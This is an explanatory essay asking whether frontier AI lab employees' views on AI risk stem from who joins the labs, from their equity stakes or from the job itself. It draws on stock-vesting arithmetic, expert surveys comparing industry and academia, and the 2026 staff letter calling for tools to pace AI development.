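# Do AI lab employees' views on AI risk come from who joins or from the equity they hold?

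## What is being explained, and how lab equity works

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of their employees receive a large part of their pay as equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to shares. Outsiders often describe these employees as more optimistic than other researchers about how fast and how safely AI will advance. One common explanation is that optimists choose these jobs and stay in them. Another is that owning equity shapes employees' beliefs. Both can be true, but they have different implications for how much to rely on what lab employees say about AI risk.

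Ana and Ben are invented researchers who trained in the same group, publish in the same venues and are about equally able. Ana has worked since 2024 at a frontier lab that pays her partly in stock. Ben teaches at a university and owns none. Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. Perhaps Ana already thought 5% when she applied to the lab, and Ben never applied because he thought 20%. Perhaps she used to agree with Ben, and a few million dollars of stock have made the more comfortable answer easier to believe. Or perhaps she has spent two years testing safeguards on unreleased models and has learned something Ben can't know. Her answer would be 5% in all three cases, so we can't tell from it alone which is true.

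### What "optimistic" can mean

People use "optimism about AI" to mean at least four separate opinions: how fast AI will advance, how likely a catastrophe is, whether development should go faster or slower, and how far the labs can be trusted. These are the four risk views, and people combine them in ways that the single word "optimism" obscures. Even "optimistic about speed" may mean that someone expects fast progress or that they favour it, and a person who expects fast progress can dread it.

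Many lab employees seem to be in that position. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 staff of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). People who expected progress to be slow anyway would have had little reason to sign. In September, Evan Hubinger, a leading scientist at Anthropic, wrote that the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade was more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

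Trust in a lab is also separate from the other views, since someone can think the danger is serious, distrust most AI companies and still trust one enough to work there. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely. They then started their own frontier lab.

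So any gap between lab staff and outsiders is a gap in a particular view, relative to a particular comparison group. Ana and Ben differ by 15 percentage points on the chance of catastrophe, but they might agree on speed, and Ana might favor slowing down more than Ben does. An explanation for one of these gaps may not explain another.

### Selection, equity and the job itself

Selection is the part of a gap in views that exists because people with certain views apply to labs, get hired by them or stay. Some selection is almost certain, since a researcher who thinks building frontier AI is reckless will mostly look for work elsewhere, and one who thinks AI will remain a minor technology has little reason to be interested. But a lab with a large safety team also attracts people who join because they are frightened of AI, so we need evidence to tell whether selection makes lab employees more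 or less worried overall.

The equity effect is the change in a person's views caused by owning equity, with the job held fixed. Suppose Ana had the same job, colleagues and access to unreleased models, but received cash of equal value instead of her stock. If she would still answer 5%, the equity effect on that view is zero. The mechanism people usually have in mind is motivated belief, a belief held partly because it is pleasant or useful and not only because of the evidence. This is different from lying. If Ana privately thinks 20% but tells journalists 5% to protect the share price, her stock has changed what she says but not what she believes.

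Those who suspect an equity effect can point to the size of the incentives. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported the critics' argument that the trillions of dollars riding on faster progress will always outweigh the push for safety. That argument is about what companies will do, and doesn't by itself establish what an individual researcher sincerely believes. The Hindustan Times account, by contrast, includes sceptics who regard some of the industry's warnings as marketing, and others who think that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons for wanting to delay their stock market listings. If money can explain both reassurance and alarm, the equity explanation will fit any evidence unless its proponents specify in advance which views a stake should push and in which direction.

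The job effect covers every other influence of working at a lab, including inside information, daily contact with the models, colleagues' opinions and loyalty to a team. These influences, too, could make a newcomer either more or less worried about AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to current lab employees, described to Mills a "continuous process of conflicted feelings and internal discussion" inside the companies.

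Equity can change the average view at a lab without changing anyone's mind. If an employee grows alarmed about AI risk and stays only because leaving would cost her a fortune, her equity has affected who works at the lab. This is selection caused by equity, and in this case it keeps a worried person at the lab.

### From offer letter to sale

How strongly an equity stake could influence someone depends on when they come to own it and when they can sell it. Suppose Ana's lab has the same share prices as Anthropic. Her number of options and the details of her vesting schedule are made up.

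Her offer letter, from September 2024, promises a salary and a grant of 96,000 stock options. An option is a right to buy one share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Ana's exercise price is $1.30, the same price Anthropic's finance chief received on his options in 2024, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Companies normally set the exercise price at the estimated value of a share on the day of the grant, so at first the options are worth something only if the company grows. Labs also grant restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees don't have to buy, so they keep some value even if the share price falls.

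Ana does not own the options yet. They become hers, or vest, over four years with a one-year cliff, so if she leaves in month eleven she gets nothing. On her first anniversary, in September 2025, 24,000 options vest together, and after that 2,000 vest each month. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most of Anthropic's restricted stock units also have a four-year service period, though those units carried a second condition that only the company's public offering could meet.

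By April 2026 Ana has 38,000 vested options, but she can't easily turn them into money because a private company's shares do not trade on an exchange. Employees of private companies usually sell through a tender offer, a sale organised by the company in which they may sell some shares to investors at a set price. Anthropic completed one that month at $25.91 a share, for a total of about $4.66 billion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Ana exercises 8,000 options for $10,400 and sells the shares for about $207,000, which leaves her roughly $197,000 before tax.

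Then the company goes public through an initial public offering (IPO), in which it sells shares to outside investors and the shares begin to trade on an exchange. Anthropic's offer price on 19 November 2026 was $83. By then Ana has 44,000 vested options left and 44,000 unvested ones. At the offer price, each half is worth about $3.6 million after the cost of exercising. If she resigned that morning, she would forfeit the unvested half but could keep the vested half by exercising it in time.

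Ana still cannot sell everything she owns. Insiders normally sign a lock-up, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* defines as an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed period after an IPO. Lock-ups commonly last three to six months and are meant to stop insiders from pushing the price down by selling all at once. Anthropic staggered its lock-up and let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% on the first day. If Ana applies that limit to her vested options and sells 4,400 shares at the day's closing price of $97.17, she clears about $422,000 before tax.

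She is left with 83,600 options, and their value now changes every minute. Anthropic's shares touched $73.85 on 25 November and $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Over those eight days, Ana's remaining stake rises from about $6.1 million to about $10.1 million, and she can do almost nothing to lock in the gain or limit a loss.

The vested and unvested halves of her stake both rise and fall with the share price, so both could give her a motive to believe good news about the company. Only the unvested half depends on her staying. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, said that Anthropic had lost very few employees and that staff understood what they would give up by leaving, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. His remark is about retention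 and is not evidence that the stock has changed anyone's opinion of AI risk.

### How large the stakes are

*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic employees held an estimated $232 billion of equity at the offer price, or roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 staff. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. Hill estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and around 5,100 hold more than $1 million. Sacra, another research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million. The estimates differ partly because Sacra counts only vested equity and assumes a somewhat lower company valuation. Both firms rely on models because Anthropic has not published individual employees' holdings.

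The company's filings give a firmer total for options. International Business Times noted that on 30 September, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. Nearly two-fifths of the gains still depended on vesting conditions.

An employee's equity depends heavily on when they were hired. Anthropic's options from 2023 and earlier have an average exercise price of 52 cents, against $2.91 for all outstanding options, and Benson thinks being early counts for more than being senior. Two people doing the same work can therefore own very different amounts. This helps researchers study the effect of equity with the job held fixed, although people who joined a small, little-known lab in 2022 may also have started with different views from those who joined in 2026.

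Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company matches employees' donations of stock. A pledge probably weakens the selfish motive for believing in the company, but someone who plans to fund malaria nets or safety research with their shares still has a reason to want the share price to rise.

There is no comparable figure for OpenAI, because its confidential IPO filing gives outsiders no share counts to work from. The company said in June 2026 that it had filed and had not decided on timing, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI now expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion,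 after investors had shown less interest than it hoped in a larger round at $1.4 trillion or more. At the lower valuation, every 1% of OpenAI that its employees own would be worth $12.5 billion. At the end of 2026, Anthropic's staff therefore hold publicly priced stock and can sell some of it, while the value of OpenAI employees' stock depends on private deals and a listing that has already been delayed.

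### Why it matters which explanation is right

Suppose a legislator has to decide how much weight to give Ana's estimate of 5% and Ben's of 20%. If selection explains the whole difference, Ana's opinion deserves as much weight as it did before she took the job, and the legislator can treat it like that of any other able researcher. But the legislator should not give the estimate more weight because many lab employees share it, since a thousand employees who all say 5% may show only which people labs attract. In that case, paying employees in cash instead of equity would not change the views of current staff, though it might eventually change who applies.

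If equity has a large effect on employees' views, the legislator should discount testimony only when it supports the speaker's financial interest, and discount it more when the speaker's stake is larger. Rules on disclosing or selling stock would also be worth considering. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic safety employee, wrote in September that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. Warnings from someone in his position would then deserve extra weight, because they run against his financial interest.

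If Ana's view comes from inside information, the legislator should give it more weight than Ben's. But the job effect also includes the influence of colleagues, and an opinion Ana picked up from them is not better informed just because she works at a lab. So the legislator would want to know what Ana has seen and whether she can show it to anyone else.

The answer is probably a mixture, in which case the size of each cause matters more than the list of causes. If selection accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points between Ana's and Ben's answers, inside information for 3 and stock for 2, correcting for the stock would move Ana's answer only from 5% to 7%. If stock accounts for 10 of the points, the same correction would move her answer to 15%, most of the way to Ben's 20%.

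## What surveys show about lab staff and other AI researchers

In studies that compare AI experts by employer, the gap depends on the question. Experts who work for companies trust AI companies far more than academics do, but the two groups give about the same chance of human extinction. In interviews, frontier lab staff were more willing than academics to believe that AI will soon automate AI research, and the people least concerned about this were mostly academics.

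All of this comes with a large reservation, because hardly any of the people who answered these surveys work at a frontier lab.

### Who counts as "industry"

Survey researchers usually find AI experts by collecting the names of people who have presented at conferences or posted papers online. They email these people a questionnaire, ask where they work, and put everyone with a corporate employer into one group. That group combines frontier lab employees with people who detect card fraud for a bank or tune a retailer's recommendations, who are unlikely to own stock in a frontier lab or to have seen an unreleased model.

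This can hide a large gap. Suppose 60% of academics and 60% of other industry researchers distrust AI companies, but only 30% of frontier lab staff do. If lab staff make up a tenth of the industry group, the figure for the whole group is 57%. The survey would show a difference of 3 percentage points between industry and academia, even though the difference between the labs and academia is 30. A survey could also suggest a gap between the labs and academia where none exists, because a large difference between industry and academia could come entirely from companies that don't work on frontier AI.

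The real share of lab staff may be less than a tenth. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey of experts over several rounds), is unusual in counting frontier companies separately. Of its 272 participants, all specialists in AI risk, nine worked at frontier AI companies, 30 at other companies and 102 at universities. In a group of nine, one person changing their answer would move the percentage by 11 points.

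Frontier lab staff are also becoming harder to reach through publications. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, thinks its latest sample probably includes too few of them because their companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws names, according to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The lab researchers who still publish may not think like their colleagues.

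Survey results can also mislead if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In the surveys below that report a response rate, between 7.6% and 15% of the people invited replied. If a lab had 1,000 researchers, 300 of them very worried about AI, and 20% of the worried researchers replied but only 5% of the others, the survey would get 60 replies from worried researchers and 35 from the rest. The response rate would be 9.5%, within the range above, but 63% of the respondents would be very worried, compared with 30% of the lab.

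If worried people are overrepresented to the same degree among the academics and lab employees who reply, both percentages are too high but the gap between them is still about right. But suppose worried lab employees reply no more often than their relaxed colleagues because they fear their employer might find out. The lab's figure is then a correct 30%, while academia's is an inflated 63%, so the survey shows a gap of 33 points between two groups with identical views.

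### Trust in AI companies

AI experts at universities and those at private companies differ most in how much they trust US companies with AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, conducted between 14 August and 31 October 2024. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work related to AI. Of those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

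A difference of 21 points is too big to dismiss, but it is hard to know how far it applies to frontier labs. The private-company group includes any business whose staff attend AI conferences, and the question was about US companies in general. An engineer at a medical software firm could reasonably answer with similar firms in mind, while a frontier lab employee might report little confidence in US companies because she is thinking of her employer's rivals. So we can't tell from the answers how far lab staff trust their own labs, which is probably what a legislator would most like to know.

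The respondents may also have differed in ways unrelated to their employers. McClain and colleagues found that 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. This gap is larger than the one between sectors, although the two come from different questions. If the company group had a larger share of men than the university group, gender could explain part of the apparent effect of employer. The researchers did not weight the answers to match the wider population of AI experts, because there are no reliable figures on its makeup, and they caution that the results represent only the people who responded.

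Even with those doubts, Pew's result is what both selection and financial interest would predict.

A question about training data comes closer to asking people to side against a commercial interest. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a preprint from University College London (UCL), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers whether AI companies should need creators' explicit permission before training models on their text or images. Such a rule would be expensive for anyone who trains large models. In industry, 43% of researchers favoured it, compared with 47% in academia, and the difference was not statistically significant. If working for a company generally shifted people's opinions towards what benefits the AI business, we might expect a larger gap. But most of these industry researchers probably don't work for a company that would bear the cost.

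### The chance of a catastrophe

The largest direct comparison of extinction estimates comes from an AI Impacts survey that is now three years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They ran the survey in October 2023, offered each participant $50, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. They described the survey vaguely in the invitations so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would not be more likely to respond, and their checks found no response bias that would change the results much.

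Some participants estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5% in both industry and academia.

Participants also answered a broader question. They assumed that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These were the median answers in each sector:

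| Long-run effect on humanity | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers put slightly more weight on good outcomes than academic researchers did, and no less on bad ones. This is possible even if each person's answers add up to 100%, because the medians in different rows come from different people and don't have to add up to 100%. The industry medians add up to 82.75% and the academic medians to 75%.

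Equal medians are limited evidence that academics and industry researchers agree, because a median doesn't reflect how high the highest answers are. For example, if five academics answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and five industry researchers answered 1%, 5%, 5%, 50% and 90%, both medians would be 5%, but the averages would be 7.6% and 30.2%. The real data could contain a similar difference. Across all participants, the average answer to the extinction question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. The sector medians don't show where those people work.

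People also tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts considerably, then jump to 10%. Grace and colleagues saw a difference of that size just from changing the question. They asked another random group of participants about extinction caused by people losing control of advanced AI. The median was 10%, even though this is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts stresses in its methods *FAQ* that all its versions of the question support a median of at least 5%, which is fair, but comparing sectors requires more precision. If wording alone can move the median by five points, a difference of a few points between employers would not mean much.

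Two other characteristics mattered more than sector. Participants who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America or Europe. The median was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little about them. Frontier labs presumably employ many people who have thought about this a lot, so on that basis alone we might expect their staff to be more worried than the average AI researcher. Grace and colleagues point out, however, that worry may lead people to think about the subject.

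AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power had doubled from 5% to 10%. The average had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so much of the apparent doubling is probably the median moving from one round number to the next. Just over half of the participants gave a chance of at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. AI Impacts' online summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, does not divide the answers by employer, so the comparison between industry and academia still relies on data from 2023.

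O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL argue against asking AI researchers for a probability of extinction, because it treats them as if they could see the future and leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. They preferred the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv since 2020. The response rate was 7.6%, and they analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector.

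Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, only 3.4% named existential risk, the danger that AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction. Another 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI under control or aligned with human values. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). When the researchers compared sectors, people in firms were more likely to worry about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and less likely to worry about the environment. The researchers report no difference on existential risk.

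A small difference between the sectors could easily have gone undetected. With groups of this size, the sectors would have had to differ by roughly 1.5 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. A worry that only 3.4% of people name could be a third more common in one sector than in the other without reaching that threshold.

This low figure is compatible with AI Impacts' higher ones because the two surveys measure different things. Someone can believe there is a 5% chance that AI will end civilisation and still say that misinformation worries them most, because misinformation is happening now. Neither survey found that company researchers are much less worried about extinction. In the UCL data, researchers at firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This is one sign of a more relaxed attitude in firms, but the question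 covers every kind of risk, from biased hiring software to extinction.

A smaller survey found that views on AI risk differed far more by speciality than by sector. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. He divided the respondents into AI safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating for the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 in academia and 1.57 among safety researchers.

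The difference of 0.3 between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. Field gives the industry share as 16.3%, which would be 18 of 111 people, but his industry averages are all exact multiples of 1/14, so they probably come from only 14 people. The same arithmetic gives seven safety researchers. Even with so few people, the gap between the safety researchers and everyone else is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, so we would expect them to be worried.

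A survey could make a lab's employees as a group look alarmed or complacent about AI risk, depending on whether it happened to reach mainly safety researchers or mainly engineers.

### How fast AI will advance

The best evidence about named frontier labs comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits, a startup and large technology companies.

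The interviews were about whether AI systems will be able to do AI research themselves. If they can, each generation of AI might help build a better one, and progress might speed up dramatically. Researchers call the extreme version of this an intelligence explosion. Most of the frontier lab staff saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements to existing methods. The academics were more divided, and several thought major obstacles remained. Former lab staff had mixed views.

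Both groups had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while a frontier lab researcher expected gradual change and disliked the "all or nothing" way people discuss the subject.

The lab staff who expected faster progress were generally not reassured by it. Of the 25 interviewees, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only 16 interviewees came from outside academia, so at least four of the nine academics must have shared this worry. But the participants who expressed minimal concern were largely academics, often because they doubted the technology would get that far. On this subject, lab staff seem to be more worried than outsiders, contrary to the usual picture.

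The interviewees had their own theories about why the labs and universities differ. One said that people inside the labs had watched earlier arguments against fast progress turn out to be false. Lab staff said that their managers encouraged discussion of these scenarios, while an academic said that a colleague who raised them at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. Lab participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs, while more sceptical participants said that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they have investors to please. These remarks are useful as hypotheses about selection, the job effect and money, but people's accounts of why others disagree with them don't test any of the three.

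The study is too small to show how large the gap is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 (14%) took part, 10 of them recruited through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. Some of those contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which may have brought in lab employees who were more worried than their colleagues. The academics were also unusual, because the team had looked for people who had published on topics such as self-improving AI. Typical academics have probably thought less about it and may be more sceptical. Five of the nine academics were doctoral students, while everyone from the labs was a research scientist, so seniority could explain some of the difference.

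The analysis also adds some uncertainty. One author devised the interview categories alone, and no second person sorted the answers to check that the results matched. The team then used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the transcripts for some comparisons between groups.

Ordinary industry researchers don't seem to share the frontier labs' expectations. In Field's earlier survey, people rated the statement that existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The average was 2.29 in industry and 2.40 in academia, so both groups leaned towards disagreement. The UCL finding that people in firms worry more about hype also suggests this. If the broader industry group is about as sceptical as academia and the frontier lab interviewees are not, industry researchers'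 survey answers are a poor substitute for the views of lab staff, at least on how fast AI will advance.

A large forecasting panel might eventually provide a better comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute. So far, attention has focused on how the panel's forecasts compare with those of the heads of the labs. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported that leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the median expert expects considerably less progress.

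This may not reflect a gap between lab employees and outsiders. Chief executives are few, and they speak to investors and customers as well as to the public. Their staff may privately expect slower progress. The panel's experts also disagree with each other. The most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. The least optimistic quarter gave 30%. A lab employee who expects very fast progress might therefore disagree with the median expert but agree with many others on the panel.

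The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round, from April and May 2026, in which panelists also judged AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Pew asked experts about the same thing in 2024. A breakdown of the panel's answers by employer, with frontier labs separated from other companies, would show whether the more favourable views are common across industry or particular to the labs.

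### Whether development should slow down

There is less evidence on whether lab staff want AI development to go faster or slower than other researchers do. Field asked his respondents when we should build AGI, with four possible answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while industry professionals were more divided. Field writes that "36" of them preferred rapid development. This must be a percentage, since he had fewer than 36 industry respondents, and it would mean five people if the group had 14.

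In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, participants chose the rate of global progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Grace and colleagues did not report these answers by sector. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ too much for us to read this as a change of opinion since 2023. The newer survey does suggest that the lab employees who signed July's petition for a way to slow AI down hold a view common in their field, though the signatures don't show what share of lab staff agree with them.

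In the UCL survey, researchers who believed AGI was inevitable were much more likely than those who did not to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). The researchers who wanted speed may not be the same ones who named these worries, but believing that powerful AI is coming seems to go with both enthusiasm and alarm.

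We would expect to find people who believe this at frontier labs. If the belief is more common among lab staff than among other researchers, the labs should have more people who want to hurry and more people who are frightened, even if nobody there owned any stock. The average view across a lab could then be close to the average at a university, even with far more disagreement among the lab's staff.

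### What no survey has measured

None of the studies described here randomly sampled frontier lab employees or broke down answers by how much equity people hold. Their sector comparisons all use data collected before 2026, so they can't show what lab staff thought after the petition, or after Anthropic's IPO let many of them start selling their shares.

A survey of a few hundred people could be large enough. If an independent group drew 400 names at random from Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff, and everyone answered, the result would normally be within about five percentage points of the true figure. The hard part would be getting the staff list and persuading people that their answers were safe from their employer. The survey would also need to ask when each person joined, what work they do, and how much vested and unvested equity they hold. Without those questions, even a perfect measurement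 of the gap between lab staff and other AI researchers would not explain it. Finding no gap would not rule out an equity effect either, because something else about lab staff could be pushing their views the other way.

The table sets out the existing comparisons by risk view. "Reversed" means that the lab group was more worried than the academics.

| Risk view | Source | What the groups answered | Gap |
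|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in companies | McClain and colleagues | Little or no confidence in US companies: 60% at universities, 39% at private companies | Large; company staff more trusting |
| Chance of catastrophe | Grace and colleagues | Median chance of extinction or similar: 5% in both sectors | Absent in the medians |
| Chance of catastrophe | O’Donovan and colleagues | 3.4% of all respondents name existential risk as their main worry | No sector difference reported |
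| Chance of catastrophe | Field | Agreement that the risks are overstated, out of 5: industry 3.57, academia 3.27, safety researchers 1.57 | Too small to trust between sectors; large for safety researchers |
| Speed of progress | Field | Agreement that existing methods can produce AGI, out of 5: industry 2.29, academia 2.40 | Absent |
| Speed of progress | Field and colleagues | Most frontier lab staff see a clear path to automated AI research; academics are divided | Apparently large, but only 16 people; lab staff expect faster progress |
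| Danger of automated AI research | Field and colleagues | Participants with minimal concern were largely academics | Reversed, in the same small sample |
| Desired pace | Field | 36% of industry respondents prefer rapid development; most safety researchers prefer to wait | Unclear between industry and academia |

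## What open letters and resignations show

During 2026, employees of frontier labs became much more willing to say in public that AI could be dangerous, even as the value of their shares rose sharply. More than a thousand signed an open letter, a few resigned, and others talked to reporters. Because no survey sampled lab staff after these events, their public acts are the best evidence of how their views changed. These acts are enough to reject a simple rule that richer employees worry less, but they don't show how worried the same people would have been without their stock.

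An act is stronger evidence of a belief when the person gives up more to do it. Giving up a grant of shares suggests that an employee means what they say, and is stronger evidence than signing an open letter that their boss has also signed, which risks almost nothing. But few employees make such sacrifices, and those who do may be unlike their colleagues.

### What the July signatories asked for

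Staff of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warned that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

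This request is modest because it would not require any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

People with different views could sign this letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. So someone who signed probably takes seriously the possibility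 that AI will need slowing, but we can't tell from their signature how likely they think a catastrophe is or whether they want slower development today.

Employees who signed were also agreeing with their managers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

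The request also did not obviously threaten the value of anyone's shares, because no lab loses ground to its rivals if they all slow down together. Anthropic could support a joint slowdown without changing its own plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that its core business plan was to use AI to improve AI.

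### How many employees signed

On launch day, the GitHub user akrolsmir saved an unofficial copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,134 signatories. The letter's page later showed 1,171, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 by the afternoon after launch day. The total grew little after the first day, so the organisers had probably collected most of the signatures before they published the letter. The number of employees they approached is unknown.

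The launch-day list included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times. It would have had about 4,500 in late July if it grew by the same percentage each month between those dates, or about 4,900 if it added the same number of people each month. On those estimates, 11% or 12% of its staff signed. OpenAI had about 5,000 employees in mid-July, according to Exame's *OpenAI já distribui média de US$ 1,5 milhão em ações* (2026), so a little under 7% of its staff signed.

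The same calculation would be misleading for Google and Meta, where most employees don't work on frontier AI. Dividing the number of signatures by the whole company's headcount would make the rate look tiny, but dividing by only the AI staff would count signatures from people outside that group, such as a security officer at Google Cloud and an engineer at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division.

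Anthropic's staff may have signed the letter at a higher rate than OpenAI's because more of them heard about it or felt safe signing it, even if they were no more worried. Suppose half the staff at each company agreed with the letter, but 22% of those who agreed at Anthropic signed it, compared with 13% at OpenAI. The signing rates would then be 11% and 6.5%, close to the real ones.

For the same reason, we can't count everyone who didn't sign as an opponent. If all the signatures were sincere, between 11% and 100% of Anthropic's staff supported the request. On the launch-day list, 267 signatories (almost a quarter) were anonymous even though senior executives had signed openly, so some employees apparently still saw a risk in using their names.

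Nobody has matched the signatories to their shareholdings. Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $98.2 billion on 30 June, four weeks before the letter. But most of the company's staff joined after 2024, so the signatories might mainly be recent hires with little stock.

We know more about Anthropic's seven founders, at least five of whom signed the letter. The seven have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, a share worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That leaves them with about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. Great wealth didn't stop most of the founders from signing, though they may have had business reasons as well as personal ones.

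### Why so few signed in October 2025

Nine months earlier, hardly any lab employees had signed a much stronger statement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute counted signatures from six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI.

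| | October 2025 statement | July 2026 letter, launch day |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | US support for developing tools to slow frontier AI |
| Anthropic staff | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI staff | 4 | 330 |
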